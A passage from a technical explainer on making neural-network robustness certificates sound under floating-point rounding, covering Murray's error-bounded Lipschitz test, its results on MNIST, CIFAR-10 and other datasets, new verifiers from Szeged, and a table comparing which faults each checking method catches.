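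Murray looked for images that this program certified but that single-precision networks misclassified after a permitted change. On three ordinary trained networks, at the usual values of $\varepsilon$, Murray found none among thousands of certified images. This is some of the best evidence that rounding rarely matters in ordinary networks, although the search was not exhaustive and the Lipschitz test leaves more slack than α,β-CROWN would.

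Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certified images now had a counterexample. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10.

The remedy is to subtract the possible rounding error from the lead. The network's computed lead at the original image may be wrong by up to $E_1$, and its lead at a changed image by up to $E_2$, so the condition becomes

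$$\text{lead}-L\varepsilon-E_1-E_2>0.$$

If the lead is 0.50, $L\varepsilon=0.45$ and the errors are at most 0.01 each, then 0.03 remains and the image passes. An image with a lead of 0.46 would pass the original test but fail this one. Murray calculates the errors layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most a known factor and adds its own rounding error, which the formula for $\gamma_n$ bounds regardless of the order of additions.

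These worst cases can be pessimistic, so Murray also runs the network in double precision and measures how far the single-precision run actually departs from it. The table gives the percentage of test examples that were classified correctly and certified:

| Network | Ignoring rounding in the network | Worst-case error | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
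| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

Each example took about 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray's program also rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches, though it certified nothing on the altered networks. Murray proved the theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the program is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks and certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. The theory excludes merged operations, special hardware routines and reduced-precision accelerators.

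The error bound could be useful beyond the Lipschitz test because it limits the difference between the real-number model and the executed network at every point in the region. If a recomputed α,β-CROWN proof showed that the real-number lead always exceeds that difference, the executed network would also be robust. Nobody seems to have combined the two, but doing so would replace a guessed safety margin, such as 0.01, with a justified one.

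The University of Szeged group behind the order-dependent networks is developing verifiers that directly account for the order of additions. In *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, Szász (2026) presents two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, and reports that only these two can bound the group's hidden behaviours. According to the February slides, the work is being prepared for publication. The slides give no running times or network sizes, so it's too early to judge whether the verifiers are practical.

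### Faults that each method would catch

Directed rounding only protects bounds against rounding error. GPUPoly and JET avoid bugs in cuBLAS because they don't use it for their bounds, but they still depend on their own GPU code and on NVIDIA's compiler, driver and hardware. If a defective GPU drops a term from a sum, rounding the remaining terms outwards won't restore it. Recomputing the bounds on a CPU catches the error whatever its cause, provided the checker shares no faulty code with the search.

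| Fault | Directed rounding on the GPU | Recomputation on a CPU | Error bound for the executed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding in the verifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bug in cuBLAS or cuDNN | Only by not using them | Yes | No |
| Defective GPU, driver or GPU compiler | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong formula, such as auto_LiRPA's for average pooling | No | Yes, if the checker has its own formula | No |
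| Branch that the search skipped | No | Yes | No |
| Mistranslated ONNX file | No | Yes, if the checker reads the original file | No |
| Rounding in the deployed network | Only if the analysis includes it, as GPUPoly's does | No | Yes |
| Faulty processor on the aircraft | No | No | No |
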